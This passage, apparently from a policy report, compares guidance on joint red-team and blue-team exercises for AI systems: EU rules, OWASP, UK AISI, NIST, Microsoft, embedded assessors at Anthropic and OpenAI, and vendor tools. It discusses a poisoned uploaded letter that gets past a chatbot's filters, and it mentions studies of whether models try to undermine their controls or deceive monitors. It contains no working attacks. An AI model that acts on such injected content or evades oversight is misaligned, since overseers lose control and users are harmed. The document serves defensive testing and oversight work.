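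The test is kept secret because security staff who know about it are likely to be more alert than usual, which would change the result. The regulation therefore defines the blue team as people who are unaware of the test. It limits knowledge of the test to the control team, the firm's management, the authority and the outside specialists, and they are asked to use a code name.

The blue team learns of the attack only when it is over. It then receives the red team's report, which covers the techniques that failed as well as those that worked. In its own report, the blue team must list what it detected at each step of the attack, with the matching log entries. Both reports must also explain why the successful attacks worked. The firm therefore has two explanations to compare before the teams meet, although the blue team writes its own after reading the red team's.

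A covert attack leaves much of a coverage table empty, because the testers follow a few routes and avoid anything likely to expose them. The joint exercise can fill some of the gaps. Both teams contribute topics, which can include attacks that the testers had no time to try or considered too risky. Older guidance, reproduced in *Purple teaming in the closure phase*, called the exercise "optional but highly recommended". The ECB has since made it mandatory to match the DORA rules.

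For attacks that the blue team struggled to detect, the ECB suggests repeating them step by step. Its guidance distinguishes several kinds of failure:

- The attack left no trace in the blue team's logs.
- The logs recorded it, but nobody detected anything malicious.
- It raised an alert that staff handled badly.
- The defenders responded, but the response didn't work.
- The response closed the attacker's route, but too late to stop the attacker from reaching the goal.

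This is more detailed than the electricity supplier's table, where "flagged" could describe any of the last three groups. The 10:52 alert came after the money had moved, so it belongs in the last group at best. If the fraud analyst had dismissed the alert, it would belong in the third group, and the supplier would need to train its staff or rewrite the alert rather than change a filter.

### Which layers can be surprised

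Under the European order, testers would upload the poisoned letter at some point in a three-month period without warning the fraud analyst, so her response would be evidence of how she works on an ordinary day.

Surprise matters less for the other layers. An input filter gives a letter the same score whether or not its engineer knows about the test, and the model's refusal training is likewise unaffected. The engineer could tighten a threshold beforehand, but the coordinator can prevent this by recording the settings. A company that can't keep a test secret for three months could therefore test its automated layers openly and save the unannounced attack for account monitoring and the people who answer its alerts.

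The European rules also let the control team propose finishing a secret test as a limited joint exercise if the blue team discovers it or might shut down a critical service in response. The regulation allows this only as a last resort and with the authority's approval. The ECB describes one version, called "catch-and-release", in which the defenders report each suspicious sign to the testers, who confirm whether they caused it. If they did, the defenders can release the blocked account or machine so that the attack continues.

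In catch-and-release, human defenders record that they have caught the red team but let it continue, much as a filter in log-only mode records what it would have blocked but lets it through. A company testing a chatbot could handle account suspensions this way, because actual suspensions would end the red team's work after a few flags.

The regulation requires the firm to submit a repair plan with expected completion dates, but it doesn't require the testers to repeat the attack once the repairs are finished. The next compulsory test may be three years away. This is an important omission for anyone who wants to use the regulation as a model for joint exercises.

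### Whether the European rules cover AI

The regulation covers the computer systems behind a firm's critical or important functions, which can include language models, although it never mentions AI. A model that helps approve payments would probably be covered, but a bank's chatbot that answers questions about opening hours probably would not. The firm must list the systems behind each function it tests and state which ones it outsources, so a rented model should appear on the list.

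Even then, the testers may never send the model a prompt. They choose a route to an agreed target, such as the payment system, and a stolen staff password may get them there sooner than an attack through the model. A bank could complete the whole procedure, including the joint exercise, and learn nothing about the filters around its model. To avoid this, the control team would have to choose a scenario that goes through the model. The regulation allows one scenario to be based on a possible future threat instead of current intelligence, which would suit a bank that has not yet seen an attack of this kind.

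### What guidance for AI asks for

Guidance written for AI is voluntary and, according to published descriptions, recommends only parts of a joint exercise. OWASP, a nonprofit that issues free advice on software security, released its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* in October 2026. The manual has eight phases, from planning to remediation, and its summary mentions "integration with defensive operations".

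NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, explained what this meant in the draft published for comment in July. For each confirmed attack, the testers supply something that helps defenders detect it. Successful attacks become automated tests that rerun when developers change the software, and they inform the blue team's monitoring rules. The draft's measures include the attack success rate and the false-positive rate. In this account, the defenders receive material after the attack but don't watch it or predict which layer will react.

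UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is addressed to developers of advanced models. It recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers off the system altogether and those that maintain the others over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
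5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

Red-team results for the third step can cover all the safeguards together or individual ones. Outsiders should either collect some of the evidence or assess what the developer collected. A developer could meet these recommendations with a series of separate red-team reports.

| Guidance | Do defenders take part? | Results for each layer? | Retest after repairs? |
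|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | Yes, after the covert attack | Detections and log entries for each attack step | Not required |
| OWASP manual, as OWASP and NeuralTrust describe it | They receive detection aids and monitoring rules | Not mentioned | Yes, through automated tests |
| UK AISI principles | Joint sessions not mentioned | One option among several | Regular reassessment |

None of the three includes every element of the supplier's exercise. The EU regulation is strongest on bringing the teams together, and the OWASP manual is strongest on repeating attacks. OWASP's separate guide, *AI security testing*, also ends its general procedure with a retest after the fixes.

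UK AISI wrote its principles before February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Its work with OpenAI later that year went further than those principles call for.

American guidance is less specific about joint work. NIST released the second public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) in January 2025. An outside summary, TrustThink's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), describes the guidance as voluntary and organized around seven objectives, including measuring misuse risk, reducing it, and monitoring and responding to misuse. A developer could pursue all of these with or without a joint exercise.

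NIST has also been working on security rules closer to the enterprise tradition. In May 2026, one of its managers expected the agency to release an AI version of its cybersecurity framework that summer, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). NIST planned to accompany it with "control overlays", sets of basic security measures adapted to different kinds of AI system. An overlay could require a company to log each layer's decision, which would help any later exercise even if the overlay didn't mention exercises.

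In NIST AI 800-3, a document on the statistics of language-model tests, NIST argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyze results. That advice applies to a coverage table, whose cells may rest on very different numbers of trials.

### Microsoft's red team

Microsoft has one of the longest public records of attacking AI products. By October 2024, its AI red team had run more than 80 operations on more than 100 products, according to Microsoft (2025). The team records its findings in a standard form that lists the person involved, the attack technique, the weakness in the system and the resulting harm. The person may be an ordinary user who triggers a dangerous failure by accident.

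A standard form makes findings from a hundred products easier to compare. But the components Microsoft lists describe how an attack succeeded, and a coverage table must also record how each defense responded, including the ones that worked. Microsoft could add these responses to the form if product engineers supplied their logs.

In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* introduced the External Red Team Alliance to bring more outsiders into this work. The alliance has two parts. The first gives unrestricted funding to 18 university laboratories on six continents. One of them, a New York University group that studies language models, received $25,000 (NYU, 2026). The second recruits specialists in particular languages, regions and kinds of attack to join Microsoft's red-team operations.

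The alliance could fill gaps in coverage tables, since a tester who speaks a language that the filter's engineers don't know may add a row the engineers would have missed. The announcement describes a larger and more varied red team, but it doesn't mention defenders taking part, retests or results for each layer, so it isn't evidence that Microsoft has adopted joint exercises.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

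Two arrangements from the autumn of 2026 put outsiders much closer to a developer's staff. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers had company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

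METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories it defined in advance, such as customer data, but METR can say publicly whether it considers a removal justified. Under the same rule, testers in a joint exercise could see a full coverage table and still publish an independent judgment of it.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. That wording could include filters against misuse, but two of the four teams have described narrower assignments.

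Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception. Both projects concern possible misbehavior by the model, whereas jailbreak tests concern misuse by the user.

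The projects overlap a little with joint exercises. One of Apollo's four topics is whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning in a model trying to undermine its controls, which is a test of a monitoring layer. Apollo can also explain publicly what conditions and limits it worked under, while the government testers left that explanation mostly to the companies.

The amount of access is in dispute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the program and the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but argued that the program didn't meet Altman's commitment. For a test of layered defenses, being embedded matters less than having permission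 to read each layer's logs and switch layers off. UK AISI had that permission without being embedded.

### Products sold as purple teaming

Some companies that say they do purple teaming may mean they bought software. *Agentic Purple Teaming* (Dror, 2025) describes a product from the security company Lasso in which automated attackers test a customer's AI application. When an attack works, the same platform can respond by blocking certain inputs, masking parts of answers or restricting access to data.

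The product automates two useful parts of a joint exercise, quick repair and repeated attack. It could help a company with many chatbots and few security staff. But Dror gives no attack success rates from before and after the repairs, and no false-positive rates. The missing false-positive rates are the more serious omission because the product changes filters automatically.

The results also lack part of what a joint exercise records. Lasso's reports connect each finding to an attack technique and the model's response, which would show the electricity supplier that the poisoned letter worked. But Dror doesn't describe comparing what the input filter, the model, the output filter and account monitoring each did. An automatic repair might even hide the most useful finding. If the platform blocked the letter by adding a rule to the model's instructions, nobody would learn that the input filter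 wasn't connected to uploads.

The vendor also supplies the attacks and the defenses, so its tests may favor attacks that its own guardrails can stop. A buyer could check for this by having another team attack the repaired application. OWASP publishes criteria for judging AI red-teaming companies and tools, which may help the buyer choose that team.

### Counting adoption and repairs

The word "purple" is therefore an unreliable measure of how common joint exercises are. If security managers were asked in a survey whether they do purple teaming on AI systems, one could truthfully answer yes because of a joint exercise at a bank, another because of a subscription to Lasso's product, and a third because of a round of adversarial training. It would be more useful to ask whether defenders watched the attack, whether anyone recorded each layer's response, and whether the testers returned after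 the repair. A survey of a testing company's customers would also have the same selection problem as the figures from Security Risk Advisors and Picus.

It is just as important to know how often findings reach the people who can fix them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of their work with government testers give examples but no rates. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* says that security teams often have to protect AI systems that they didn't design, didn't know about and can't easily test. If so, a report may reach a security team that has no authority over the filter. Forrester's claim is an analyst firm's judgment and doesn't measure how common the problem is.

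European authorities should already have much better data on financial firms, because firms must report the root cause of every finding, the planned repair, the expected completion date and the staff responsible. The plans need to stay confidential, but the authorities could publish aggregate figures, such as the share of repairs that firms finished on time and how often the red and blue teams disagreed about a cause. Developers of language models could publish the same figures without revealing how any attack worked.

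### What stands in the way

A full European test takes a lot of time and skilled labor. The red team needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. The intelligence provider needs at least two people, and the authority assigns a test manager and an alternate. That makes at least seven people, not counting the firm's own staff, compared with six for the supplier's entire exercise. The regulation lets firms hire less qualified specialists in exceptional circumstances if they manage the added risk, which suggests that regulators expected a shortage of qualified people.

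If a firm used all the time allowed for preparation and the closing stages, and the covert attack lasted the minimum 12 weeks, the repair plan would come about 60 weeks after the authority's notice, not counting time for approvals. This is too slow for language models, because a finding about one model's refusals may not apply to the next, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 within two months of each other in the summer of 2025. Companies would need shorter exercises, with automated attacks between exercises.

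A tabletop discussion takes fewer resources than an attack on live systems. The ECB recommends such discussions for exploring alternative attacks and for including managers, and says hands-on replays take a lot of resources to prepare. A discussion would help the supplier decide who should freeze an account at night. It would be much less useful for predicting whether a filter will catch a letter, because even the filter's engineer can't reliably tell without running it.

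A blue team that has just learned of a successful three-month attack may also find it hard to start cooperating with the attackers, and the two sides may not understand each other's technical language. The ECB advises the red team to explain its methods clearly and acknowledge what the defenders did well. Defenders would have less reason to be open about mistakes in front of the official who regulates them, so the regulation strongly encourages authorities not to let a test manager supervise the same firm during the test.

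**Missing logs.** The ECB's first kind of failure, an attack that leaves no trace, is especially likely with language models because many companies rent a model that runs on its developer's computers. The supplier in the example could log its own filters and every tool call, but if the developer runs its own classifier, the supplier may see only a refusal or an error. It couldn't tell whether the classifier or the model's training had stopped the attack, and would have to combine both into a single column headed "provider". It also couldn't switch either to log-only mode.

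The supplier can still test everything around the rented model, including the unconnected filter and the credit tool. It needs the developer's help to test the rest, and it should ask for permission first, because the developer's account monitoring might otherwise ban it during the exercise. A contract could require the developer to report which safeguard stopped a request and to give notice of changes. The European rules make cooperation somewhat easier by allowing a provider's staff to join the control team or the blue team. A developer with thousands of small customers is unlikely to join an exercise with each of them, so it might run one exercise and share the relevant results.

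When more people see a coverage table, more people can leak it to attackers. To reduce this risk, the European rules restrict information about the test to those who need it, forbid testers to disclose results without authorization, and require them to delete stolen passwords securely. The authority's test managers can also ask for reports to omit sensitive details.

A company could keep the exact prompts in a separate, more secure file, so that someone who stole the table would learn the weak spots but not get working attacks. The engineers who repair and retest each layer would need both the table and the prompts. Managers and outside auditors could usually work from the table alone, and the company could delay publishing a version until the repairs have passed a retest.
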